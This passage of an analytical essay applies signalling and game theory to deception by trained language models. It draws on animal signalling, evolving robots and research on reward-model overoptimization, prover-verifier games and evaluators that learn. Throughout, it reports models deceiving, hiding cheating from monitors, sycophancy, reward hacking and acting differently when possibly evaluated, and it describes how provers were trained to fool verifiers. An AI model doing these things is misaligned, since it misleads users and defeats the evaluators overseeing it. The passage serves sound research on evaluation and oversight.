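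The table of tests shows how much the situation matters. GPT-5 Thinking deceived about five times as often when its web tools were broken as in ordinary conversations. The situation also mattered in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, where Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured how often GPT-5 took covert actions in 24 test environments. Overall, the model was less deceptive in samples where it mentioned that it might be under evaluation. But this relationship was not consistent within individual environments, so differences between the environments explained the overall pattern.

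The drongo is a closer parallel to a model than the hoverfly is, because the same bird gives true and false alarms and lies when there is food to steal. Babblers can't stop listening to it, since they would lose its real warnings. Siberian jays defend themselves by judging the caller, but that doesn't help against a sender like this, and neither does relying on a model's overall reputation for accuracy. Capuchins judge the context instead, which is more useful. Users can be more suspicious when a task may be impossible, or when a model reports work that they did not see it do.

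A low average rate of deception can hide situations where deception is much more common. Suppose one conversation in ten involves something the model cannot do, and the model deceives in 19 per cent of those conversations and 0.1 per cent of the rest, or about 2 per cent overall. A user who trusts the model only when the rate is below 10 per cent should ignore it in the first kind of conversation and believe it in the rest. But if the user cannot tell which kind of conversation it is, the 2 per cent average makes it reasonable to believe the model every time, including when it is least reliable.

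The parallel with animals is weakest on what keeps the rate of deception stable. Hoverflies stop spreading because birds start to eat them, and false begging is limited because parents sometimes refuse. OpenAI's rates fell between o3 and GPT-5 because developers changed what they rewarded, and there is no sign that users had stopped believing o3. So a rate of 2 per cent is not evidence of a hybrid equilibrium, and it need not be the lowest rate that training can reach. An experiment could test the fifth view by letting evaluators ignore a model's claims and continuing to train the model in response. If the view is right, a moderate penalty for false claims should make the evaluators more trusting without making the model much more honest, while raising the evaluators' loss from a false claim should make the model lie less.

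## Sixth view: training need not follow signalling theory

The fifth view predicts that a moderate penalty for false claims will not change how often a model lies, but this prediction applies only once the model and its evaluators have settled into a hybrid equilibrium. The other views rely on equilibria too, for instance to predict how vague an adviser will be or which sellers will stay silent. An equilibrium would last if the players reached it, but they may never reach it. On the sixth view, a model's honesty after training depends on where the model started, how training changes it and when training stops, as well as on the payoffs.

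### Which starting points lead to honesty

Biologists use the replicator equation to study how a population reaches an equilibrium. In this equation, a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. The starting populations that end up at a given outcome form that outcome's basin of attraction. A stable equilibrium can have a small basin, which makes it unlikely to arise from a random start.

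In *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, Huttegger and Zollman apply this test to the guessing game, in which sender and receiver have identical interests. If the two states are equally likely, almost every starting population ends up communicating perfectly. If one state is nine times as likely as the other, many populations end up with no communication. A receiver that ignores the sender and always guesses the more likely state is right 90 per cent of the time, so it has little to gain by listening. With three equally likely states, about 5 per cent of starting populations end up communicating only partly.

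Conflicting interests make honesty harder to reach. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, begging can cost enough to keep healthy chicks honest. Honest begging is then the only equilibrium in which any player who changed strategy would do worse. But Huttegger and Zollman found in 2010 that populations were more likely to end up in an equilibrium without informative signals, and in some cases fewer than 20 per cent of random starts led to honesty. Kane and Zollman tried 1,000 randomly chosen versions of the game with 1,000 starting populations each. In almost half of the versions, extremely few starting populations led to honest begging.

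Wagner (2013), in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, found the same problem in Spence's job market. Suppose half of the workers are productive, and education costs them 0.6 and the others 1.2. Some employers pay educated workers 2 and the rest 1, while others pay everyone 1.5. Education raises a productive worker's wage by 1 at the first kind of employer and by nothing at the second, so it is worthwhile for them only if more than 60 per cent of employers reward it. But rewarding education gives employers more accurate wages only if more than half of the workers follow the honest strategy, assuming the rest skip education whatever their ability.

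If both shares start above these thresholds, they rise together until everyone is honest. If both start below, honest signalling disappears. When each share is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, the first case occurs 20 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. In the remaining half of cases, the outcome depends on which side adjusts faster.

Wagner's full calculations, which also include the case where all workers get educated, confirm that the honest outcome has a small basin. When education costs too little to deter the less productive workers, a hybrid equilibrium is possible, and its basin was larger than the honest outcome's. This held both when players imitated successful rivals and when they switched to their best reply. Huttegger's *Robustness in Signaling Games* (2007) similarly reports that the basic results of the replicator equation carry over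 to several other evolutionary processes. Wagner's results did support one standard prediction, because the fully honest outcome with the largest basin was the one with the least costly education that still deters cheats.

Learning can also produce more communication than equilibrium analysis predicts. Huttegger and Zollman describe another model by Wagner, in which the sender and receiver have completely opposed interests. The only equilibria are uninformative, but under the replicator equation partial communication keeps appearing and breaking down. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, however, reinforcement learners played the Sir Philip Sidney game, and for a certain range of payoffs most of them learned to hand over the resource without waiting for a signal.

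Some of these failures are unavoidable. Garrido-Merchán discusses theorems showing that there is no general guarantee of reaching equilibrium when each player learns without using the others' payoffs. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) reports a 2019 argument by Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras that game theorists should study whatever learning produces, and treat its failure to reach equilibrium as a flaw in the concept of equilibrium.

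### One policy instead of a population

Training adjusts a single set of weights, while the replicator equation describes rivals that replace one another, but the two are similar because a policy's possible answers to a prompt resemble a population, with each answer's probability as its share. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* notes that the replicator equation is the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm that multiplies the probability of each option by a factor that grows with its payoff. The rule for the best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, multiplying each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β).

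That rule gives the end point of training, and ordinary gradient updates may take a long time to get there. Suppose a model stores one adjustable number for each possible answer to a prompt, and turns these numbers into probabilities in the usual way. On average, an update then changes an answer's number in proportion to

p × (r − r̄)

where p is the answer's probability, r its reward and r̄ the policy's average reward. The factor p appears because the model has to write an answer before training can reinforce it. A rare lie therefore grows far more slowly than it would under natural selection.

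The table shows how long a false answer takes to reach half of all outputs when it earns one point more than the truth and there is no KL penalty. The units of time are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| False answer's starting share | Time under the replicator equation | Time under gradient updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |

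A lie that starts at 0.1 per cent of outputs takes about three times as long to spread under selection as one that starts at 10 per cent, but 76 times as long under gradient updates. If a developer stopped gradient training after 50 units of time, the lie that started at 10 per cent would make up about 99 per cent of outputs, while the other would still be close to 0.1 per cent. Both lies earn the same reward, and the equilibrium is the same in both cases. Real training algorithms rescale their updates, which may narrow the gap, but they too can reinforce only what the model writes.

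Another difference is that a policy uses the same weights in every state. In the mating game, lying can spread among low-quality males without changing what high-quality males do. Training a language model in one situation can change its behaviour in another, as when Bottman and Oblomkov's code models learned to find bugs and then called about half of the correct functions buggy. Similarly, a model that gets most of its reward on tasks where the evaluator can check the answer may also be honest on tasks where the evaluator can't.

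### Starting from human writing

Language models also start differently from the simulated populations, which begin with random mixtures of strategies, so their signals have no meaning at first. A language model learns first from human writing, in which words have settled meanings and people often say what they believe, so it may begin training on rewards well inside the honest basin. If so, the small basins that biologists measured from random starts make honesty look less likely than it is.

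The best evidence that starting points matter for language models comes from Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles. A model trained with a low reward from the start mostly bluffed, while a model trained with a higher reward first was mostly honest under the same low reward. Longer training might have closed the gap, but the order of the rewards clearly affected honesty by the time the runs stopped.

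Applying signalling theory also requires knowing what the sender wants, and all five earlier views infer this from the reward. Suppose a customer-service model earns reward whenever a customer marks a problem as solved. Training might leave it with a tendency to solve problems, or to convince customers that their problems are solved. If customers are usually right, both tendencies earn about the same reward, so the reward does not show which one the model has learned. But they lead to different behaviour when customers cannot judge the result. After deployment there may be no reward, so even the functional definition of deception, which depends on whether the sender benefits, has to rely on what the training reward would have been.

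### Robots that learned to mislead

The best reply to the sceptic is that even when learners started far from any equilibrium, their signals have changed as the theory predicts. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues simulated robots that could switch on a blue light. A neural network with 30 connections, initially set at random, controlled each robot. The arena contained food and poison, which both gave off red light and looked the same except at close range. A robot gained a point for each moment it spent at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison.

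Producing light did not itself lower a robot's fitness. But only eight of the ten robots in a colony could feed at once, so a robot that drew others to the food had to compete with them. Floreano and colleagues compared four treatments. Colonies consisted of either clones or unrelated robots, and the next generation descended from either the best fifth of individual robots or all the robots in the best fifth of colonies. They ran each treatment 20 times, with 100 colonies evolving for 500 generations in each run.

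| Colony | Selection | Effect of having lights, compared with robots whose lights were disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | More food |
| Clones | Best individuals | More food |
| Unrelated robots | Best colonies | More food |
| Unrelated robots | Best individuals | Less food |

In the last treatment, the robots lit up when they were far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs they were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that in early generations the robots lit up at random, so the light was brightest where robots gathered to feed, and approaching it was a good strategy. Robots that lit up elsewhere then drew rivals away from the food. This is deception in the functional sense, though the robots' networks were far too simple to have intentions. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if responding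 to it put robots at a disadvantage.

The same experiment supports the sceptic on a different point, because the payoffs favoured honest signalling in all 20 runs but did not determine which honest system evolved. When clones competed as colonies, the robots signalled near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight. Signalling near the food scored higher on average (260 against 197), but no colony line switched systems in the last 200 generations. Changing either the signal or the response alone would have ruined communication.

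### When food was contested

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at unrelated robots competing as individuals. Each of the 20 runs again had 1,000 robots in groups of ten and lasted 500 generations. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the direction of the brightest blue light predicted the direction of the food.

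Robots that had to flash at random revealed the food's location by gathering there, and others learned to follow the light. When flashing could evolve, the information the light gave about the food's location rose to 0.12 by generation 16 and then fell sharply. From about generation 52, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

But the light never became completely uninformative. As it became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up near the food attracted fewer rivals and lost less by it. Selection against lighting up became too weak to eliminate the behaviour, and mutation kept reintroducing it. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through, robots lit up near the food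 8 per cent of the time instead of 12, but the light was just as informative because more robots had gathered at the food.

Another possible explanation for the low rates of deception in deployed models is that training penalises false statements too seldom to remove them. Similarly, the robots kept an unprofitable habit because it had become too harmless for selection to remove. In a hybrid equilibrium, false signals last because senders and receivers have adjusted to each other. Running the same training for longer should therefore reduce deception if the penalties are too rare, but leave its rate about the same if it comes from a hybrid equilibrium.

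### What carries over to language models

The robots and language models are both trained by adjusting a neural network according to a score for its behaviour, and both send messages that take almost no resources to produce. Neither kind of training needs a sender that reasons about equilibria. The robots are therefore good evidence that a conflict of interest built into the score can produce misleading signals in a network that began without any.

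But selection compared 1,000 rival controllers in each generation, while gradient training changes one policy a little at a time. The robots also had to develop a signal and a response together. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes this as the main difficulty in evolving communication, because either one may be useless or harmful without the other. A language model and its evaluator already share a language, so a false sentence can earn reward from the start of training. That should make deception easier for the model to learn than it was for the robots, although the model may also start with a stronger tendency to be honest.

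The roles also differ. Every robot both sent and received signals, and its response to light evolved along with its signals, whereas a reward model may stay frozen throughout a run. The closest parallel to selecting whole colonies would be rewarding a group of AI agents for their joint result. The robot results suggest that such agents would learn to inform one another accurately. Whether they also informed people outside the group accurately would depend on how those reports affected the joint reward.

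The robots' deception shows only that rewards pushed signals in a certain direction. Several of the earlier views' predictions depend only on this, but others hold only if both sides keep adjusting until neither can gain by changing.

| Prediction | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A false output that scores above the honest one becomes more common | The model sometimes writes it, and training lasts long enough |
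| Penalising reasoning that mentions cheating favours cheating without such reasoning | The model sometimes cheats that way, and it earns more than honest work |
| A reward for encouragement makes assessments too favourable | Favourable assessments score higher |
| Good news becomes vaguer than bad news as the bias grows | Receivers learn to discount what the sender claims |
| Sellers who can prove their quality disclose it, except the worst | Buyers become more sceptical of silence as better sellers disclose |
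| A moderate penalty does not change the rate of lying | Senders and receivers both reach the point of indifference |

The predictions in the top half can still fail outside the situations that training covered, because shared weights may generalise in ways the reward didn't favour. Within those situations, the predictions are fairly reliable. For example, when the detector missed many lies, Cundy and Gleave's policies lied much more under GRPO, which scored the policies' own answers, than under DPO, which didn't.

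The predictions in the bottom half remain almost untested in trained language models. Cundy and Gleave's simulated raters followed a fixed rule, Bottman and Oblomkov used a program as the checker, and El and Zou's customers were copies of a model that did not learn. None of these evaluators could discount the policy's claims more heavily as the policy changed, so the experiments could not have produced the vagueness or the unravelling that the equilibrium models predict.

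## Whether the evaluator is fixed or learns

A receiver that never changes its response will reward a false signal however common that signal becomes. In the mating game, once all the low-quality males lie, a female who keeps believing them gets an average payoff of 0.6, compared with 1 if she learns to refuse. Learning therefore prevents her worst outcome but does not restore honest signalling.

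Biologists usually assume that receivers adapt. In a 1984 chapter on animal signals, John Krebs and Richard Dawkins described signalling as a contest between manipulators, whose signals exploit how other animals respond, and receivers, which evolve resistance. They expected conflicts of interest to produce loud, repetitive signals, like advertisements aimed at people who have learned to ignore them. They expected quiet signals where interests coincide, because receivers then have no reason to resist.

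A frozen reward model cannot develop resistance during a training run, but developers can replace it or train it alongside the policy. This choice matters most for predictions that depend on receivers becoming more sceptical.

### How a frozen evaluator fails

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what a policy gains and loses by training against a fixed reward model. Having people judge answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and trained policies against the smaller models. They could then compare a policy's score from the smaller model with its score from the large one.

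The true score rose at first and then fell, while the score the policy was earning kept going up. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β describe how good the reward model is, and larger reward models had a smaller β. The peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α at 1 and β at 0.5, for example, the true score peaks at about 1.4 when d is 2.7. It is back to the starting model's level when d is 7.4, and any further training makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

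They found a similar formula for a simpler method, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They chose the formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Noise causes part of the shortfall. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus random error, and the two vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point above average in true quality. This noise wastes some of the training but cannot make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it will keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

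The curves measure quality, not how many high-scoring answers misled anyone. They also show the effect of the KL penalty, which helped keep some of Cundy and Gleave's policies honest. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving far, but at a given distance, a policy trained with the penalty was no better than one trained without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

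The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found the same rise and fall in direct methods such as DPO, which train on a fixed set of comparisons and so also have a frozen evaluator.

A language model can also be the frozen receiver. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, a sender with 3 billion parameters learned to argue for a claim to a larger model, and its reward depended only on the larger model's final position. Over three rounds of conversation, the sender moved the receiver by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale before training and by 0.38 points after. The frozen receiver could not learn to discount a sender that always argued for the claim.

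The sender's gains carried over to two receivers it had not trained against. Its effect on Mistral 7B rose from 1.34 points to as much as 1.67, and its effect on Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.80 to 0.87. The sender had therefore learned more than the quirks of one receiver. Because these receivers did not adapt, the figures leave open how long the gains would last against receivers that do.

### Refreshing the reward model

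Developers can collect new comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers the same distance d but uses k reward models in succession, each for an equal part of the way, the true score becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The table gives the true score for the example above, with α at 1 and β at 0.5.

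| Distance from the starting model (d) | One reward model throughout | A new reward model halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 7.4 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | −1.5 | 2.0 |

The formula implies that using k reward models in turn moves the peak k times further out and makes it k times as high. This cannot hold indefinitely as k grows, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. They also assumed that each new reward model would be as good as the last, and they did not test the prediction. Refreshing the reward model leaves α unchanged, so it does not address noise. It helps by training the reward model on the kinds of output that the policy has started to produce.

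More recent methods update the reward model during training, and they differ in what it learns from. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method in which the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model learns from them, and the updated reward model then scores the policy. The paper calls this improvement self-supervised, so the reward model learns without new human judgements. Such a reward model can keep up with the style of the policy's outputs, but it cannot learn from the outputs alone which of them are true. Similarly, a peahen could not learn which displays indicate a good mate if she watched only the displays and never saw any chicks.

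*Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and the reward model together on problems where a fixed rule can compare the answer with a known solution. The rule is very reliable when it marks an answer as correct, so the reward model has dependable examples to learn from. The paper reports that this reduces reward hacking and improves the policy, but the method only works on tasks whose answers a rule can check.

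Another approach keeps the reward model and adds penalties as problems appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model checks the answers that training is currently reinforcing for signs of reward hacking. It writes each pattern it finds as a criterion, and a judge penalises answers that match it, starting with the next batch. Unlike Cundy and Gleave's detector, which stayed the same while the policy found lies that it missed, this list of criteria can grow in response. An exploit that the separate model never detects still earns full reward.

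In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy, the Hacker, to exploit a frozen reward model, and a second model, the Auditor, to recognise the exploits from the reward model's activations. What each model learned carried over to tasks it had not been trained on. A Hacker that had practised gaming code also became more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell users what they want to hear, although it got no reward for that. An Auditor trained on one kind of task helped to suppress exploits on others.

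### A sender that learns and a receiver that keeps up

Economists have studied the opposite extreme, a receiver that adapts instantly. The sender in *The Algorithmic Advantage* is a simple learning program that plays a version of the adviser's game. The possible states are evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. The program stores an estimated payoff for each combination of state and message, and after each round it moves the estimate for the combination it used slightly towards the payoff it received. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate and occasionally sends one at random. The receiver does not see the state, but it knows exactly how often the program sends each message in each state and always takes the best action given that knowledge.

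When the program and the receiver have the same interests, babbling cannot last. Suppose all messages are equally common in every state, and by chance the program starts to send "red" slightly more often when the state is 0.9. The receiver then responds to "red" with an action slightly above 0.5. That raises the program's payoff from "red" in state 0.9 and lowers it in state 0.1, so the program sends "red" more often in state 0.9 and less often in state 0.1. Messages can acquire meaning this way because the receiver responds to even the smallest difference in how they are used.

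The paper proves that any stable outcome is highly informative. In a stable language, states that share a message are neighbours, the middle state has a message that no other state uses, and neighbouring groups of states differ in size by at most one. With 21 states, the worst stable language divides the ten states on each side of the middle into groups of one, two, three and four. Measured in steps between states, the squared errors left within the groups add up to 15, compared with 770 if the receiver had no messages at all, so the language delivers 98 per cent of the possible benefit. In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, the results ranged from this worst case to 99.5 per cent.

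No simulation in this set-up reached complete honesty, even when the sender started out fully honest, because senders sometimes chose messages at random. If an otherwise truthful sender picks its message at random 20 per cent of the time, a receiver who hears "0.9" will allow for this and choose 0.82, and one who hears "1.0" will choose 0.90. A sender in state 0.9 then does best by saying "1.0", even though their interests don't conflict. Reducing the randomness very slowly nearly always led to full honesty, but it left the sender worse off when interests differed.

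If the sender's bias exceeds half the gap between neighbouring states, the program never settles on an equilibrium. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states shared a message. Each state below them kept taking over a message that a higher state had used. The message the lowest state abandoned was then sent only by chance, so the receiver treated it as uninformative. States near the middle began to use it, and the cycle continued.

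The receiver learned more from this constantly changing language than it would have in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game, and both sides earned more on average. The sender always exaggerated, but the receiver had already allowed for it. The language models that played the adviser in the second view similarly added the bias to every report.

The result depends on the receiver updating its interpretation of messages as their meaning changes. Suppose a message that used to mean 0.40 now comes from advisers whose plans are worth 0.30. A client who knows the current meaning invests 0.30. A client who still uses the old meaning invests 0.40, which is what an adviser with a bias of 0.1 wants. The same message is therefore honest for the first client and deceptive for the second.

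The paper finds that its results also hold for receivers that learn, provided they learn faster than the sender. It conjectures that a receiver that lags behind would get less information, because the sender would over-correct against outdated responses, and that communication might collapse into babbling, where messages carry no information. A reward model that developers update between rounds of training lags in this way, so the paper leaves open the case closest to common practice. More encouragingly, in simulations where departing from a message's ordinary meaning carried a small penalty, or where some receivers took messages literally, the sender tended to settle on the ordinary meanings.

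### When both sides learn at the same pace

*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) simulates a sender and a receiver that are both learning programs of this simple kind, with the same learning rate. It runs a six-state game 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias. Play usually settled very close to an equilibrium. Messages became less informative as the bias grew. At intermediate levels of bias they were about as informative as in the best equilibrium or the next best, and at high levels the programs babbled, meaning their messages were uninformative.

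These simulations ended in equilibria, whereas the biased sender facing an instantly adapting receiver never settled. One likely reason is that the random choices here faded out completely, so neither side had to allow for them in the end. The receiver's slower learning may matter too, but nobody has varied the two separately. Both programs were far simpler than a language model, since they stored a separate number for every choice and what they learned in one state did not carry over to another.

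Garrido-Merchán points out that methods designed for a single learner apply when the other player is fixed, but lose their guarantees when both learn. A developer who lets the evaluator learn therefore gains a chance of resistance but gives up some predictability.

### Training a model to fool the checker

A developer can also prepare an evaluator for attacks before relying on it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems whose answers they knew. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how convincing they were. The prompt assigned the prover either a helpful role, in which it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, in which it should write wrong ones that convince it.

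Training went through several rounds, each with the same steps.

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against this verifier in both roles. If a solution scores 0.8 above the average for its batch, the helpful prover earns 0.8 when it is correct and loses 0.8 when it is wrong, and the sneaky prover's rewards are the other way round. Any solution that scores below average earns −1.
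3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original weights.

The theory treats this as a game in which the verifier moves first and expects the prover to make the best possible reply. Kirchner and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium the helpful prover is always right and convincing, and no wrong solution convinces the verifier. Because a perfect verifier makes no errors, a verifier that moves first can always choose to make none. If some wrong solution could convince it, the sneaky prover would write that solution, and the verifier would have made an error. The proof assumes that the prover can write anything and that the verifier can be perfect, and neither is true of real models.

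For comparison, they also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on. When training included the verifier, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and correct much more often. The helpful prover was about 60 per cent accurate, compared with 80 per cent for the prover trained only for correctness.

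The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers whose only task was to deceive it. After the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size could still be fooled until the fourth round. A verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust.

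One variation is close to ordinary preference training with a refreshed reward model. The prover was not assigned a role and was rewarded with whatever score the verifier gave. In each round it eventually learned to write wrong solutions that scored well, but this generally took longer in later rounds, which agrees with the prediction that refreshing the reward model postpones the fall in true quality. However, the verifier was trained on known answers in every round, and developers don't have known answers for most of the questions people ask.

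### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues call the drop from 80 to 60 per cent a legibility tax, the accuracy a model gives up to make its work easy to check. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid most of it by dividing the prover's work between two models. They first train a solver only to find correct answers and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, must keep the solver's answer while rewriting its work so that a small verifier can check it. A sneaky translator, which knows the correct answer, tries to write a convincing argument for a different one.

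They prove that every equilibrium of this game has a faithful translator, meaning one that always gives the solver's answer, and a verifier that accepts the translator's correct solutions and no incorrect ones. They also prove the converse, that any such pair is an equilibrium with a suitable sneaky translator. The solver may be wrong, in which case the verifier should reject its answer.

Kim and Lee tested the method on 1,024 school mathematics problems, with small models throughout.

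| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The ordinary game may also have done poorly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing the proof. The translator's output generally became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not ask people to check the solutions.

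In the theorem, a faithful translator earns more for a more convincing argument even if the solver's answer is wrong. This does no harm at an equilibrium, where the verifier accepts nothing false. But a real verifier makes mistakes, and the trained solver was wrong on 43 per cent of the test problems, so these rewards would have given the translator a reason to argue well for false answers. In the experiment, the translator instead lost reward for arguing convincingly for a wrong answer. This removes the conflict of interest, but it again requires someone to know which answers are wrong.

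### Resistance or an arms race

The argument for evaluators that learn is that models eventually exploit fixed ones. The true score fell in every fixed-reward experiment that trained for long enough, while verifiers trained against their attackers became harder to fool. But Krebs and Dawkins's account of signalling as a contest between manipulators and receivers suggests that each improvement in the receiver produces better manipulators.

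The sneaky prover gave some support to this worry. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones had only one small flaw. People also became worse at spotting the wrong solutions, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study was a pilot with design flaws. But their training rewarded the sneaky prover for being wrong, and a developer can discard it afterwards. When they trained a prover without roles, a pilot with the same kinds of flaws found no significant change in how well people judged its solutions. So there is little evidence that refreshing an evaluator makes a model's ordinary errors harder or easier for people to spot.

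An evaluator can still reduce the number of false answers and leave more people misled. Suppose a model gives 100 false answers in every 1,000, and readers notice 60 of them, so 40 mislead someone. After several rounds against a better evaluator, it gives only 50 false answers, but they are the subtle ones, and readers notice only 5, so 45 mislead someone. The evaluator's records would show only the drop in false answers. To detect the rise in misleading ones, a developer would have to measure how many false answers readers miss.

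An evaluator that learns from the truth should do better in such a contest than one that learns only from the policy's outputs. The successful cases in this section all had that advantage. The receiver in *The Algorithmic Advantage* knew exactly how the sender behaved in every state, and the verifiers learned from problems with known answers. A developer who relies on human judgements for the truth can afford only a limited number, which limits how often the evaluator can learn. Gao and colleagues found that reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. With 20,000 new comparisons, a developer who fitted each reward model only to fresh ones could update it about ten times. More frequent updates would shorten the evaluator's lag but leave too little data for each one.

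## Whether raters and end users want the same thing

Raters don't have to rely on the answers they approve, so they may not reward what users need, as developers assume when they use human judgements to keep an evaluator up to date. Honesty can therefore depend on how two people with different interests respond to the same text. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows when a second reader makes a sender more honest towards the first, and when less honest.

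### One message, two readers

Suppose an AI model assesses a user's business plan, which is either sound (state 1) or flawed (state 2). A rater and the user each read the assessment and act on it. The model gains v₁ from a reader who treats a sound plan as sound, v₂ from a reader who treats a flawed plan as flawed, and 0 from a reader who acts wrongly. If v₁ or v₂ is negative for a reader, the model does better when that reader is mistaken in that state.

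With only one reader, a model that admits a flaw earns v₂ and a model that hides it earns 0. The reader can therefore believe the model only if v₂ is not negative, and likewise only if v₁ is not negative. When both people read the same message, the model's payoffs from them add up, so only the two sums need to be non-negative.

| Farrell and Gibbons's name for the case | Payoffs from the rater | Payoffs from the user | Sums | Honest with the rater alone? | Honest with the user alone? | Honest with both? |
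|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided discipline | 3, −1 | 1, 2 | 4, 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Subversion | 1, −2 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 | No | Yes | No |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 2 | 2, 1 | No | No | Yes |

Under one-sided discipline, a model that admits a flaw to the rater alone loses 1. If the user also reads the admission, the model gains 2 from the user, for a net gain of 1. The rater can then trust the shared message, though it could not trust the same message sent to it alone. Under subversion, the user could trust the model in private, but once the rater also reads the answer, an admission leaves the model 1 worse off overall and neither reader can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons give the everyday example of a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less candid if the subject will read it.

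Mutual discipline requires a sender to be tempted to mislead its two audiences in opposite directions. A firm wants its lenders to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not. It would lie to each in private, but it can't make both claims in a single public statement. A sender that would be honest with each reader separately will also be honest with both together, because its net gain from honesty with both is the sum of its net gains with each, and neither of those is negative.

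These conditions make honesty possible but don't guarantee it, because babbling is always an equilibrium too. A sender may also prefer to be vague. Suppose two employees each think they have an even chance of promotion, and each will stay as long as they think the chance is above a third. A boss who has already chosen one of them can keep both by saying nothing. A model could benefit in the same way if a rater and a user disagree but can each read a vague answer as supporting their own view.

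In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested the game in a laboratory. They found that senders conveyed more information when an honest equilibrium existed, and that adding a second audience changed what senders told the first.

### Readers who disagree by degrees

With two states, a sender can only tell the truth or reveal nothing. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) uses the adviser's game, where the state can be any number between 0 and 1. The sender wants both receivers to choose an action equal to the state, while each receiver wants an action that differs from the state by that receiver's own bias. Goltsman and Pavlov prove that a sender who makes one public statement communicates as if to a single receiver with the average bias. The limit of 1/4 from Crawford and Sobel's game applies to that average.

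| Receivers' biases | Separate private messages | One public message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 | Exact for the unbiased receiver, nothing for the other | Nothing for either |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | Nothing for either | Exact for both |
| 0 and 0.4 | Exact for the unbiased receiver, nothing for the other | A choice of two messages, for both |

When one receiver is unbiased and the other's bias is between 0.25 and 0.5, public and private messages both convey some information. If losses are squared errors, the sender does better with a public message up to a bias of about 0.29 and with private messages above that.

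A sender can also combine the two, with a public announcement followed by private detail. Goltsman and Pavlov show that this often conveys more than either method alone, because the announcement commits the sender to one story and the private messages can be tailored to each receiver. But they also find that a sender can gain by holding back private detail, since too much of it can make the announcement unreliable. Suppose the biases are 0 and 0.27, so that a public statement can honestly divide plans into weaker and stronger ones. If the sender also tells the unbiased receiver the exact quality, the announcement no longer affects what that receiver believes. The sender then chooses the announcement only for its effect on the other receiver, and a bias of 0.27 is too large for honest talk.

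### Training counts only the rater

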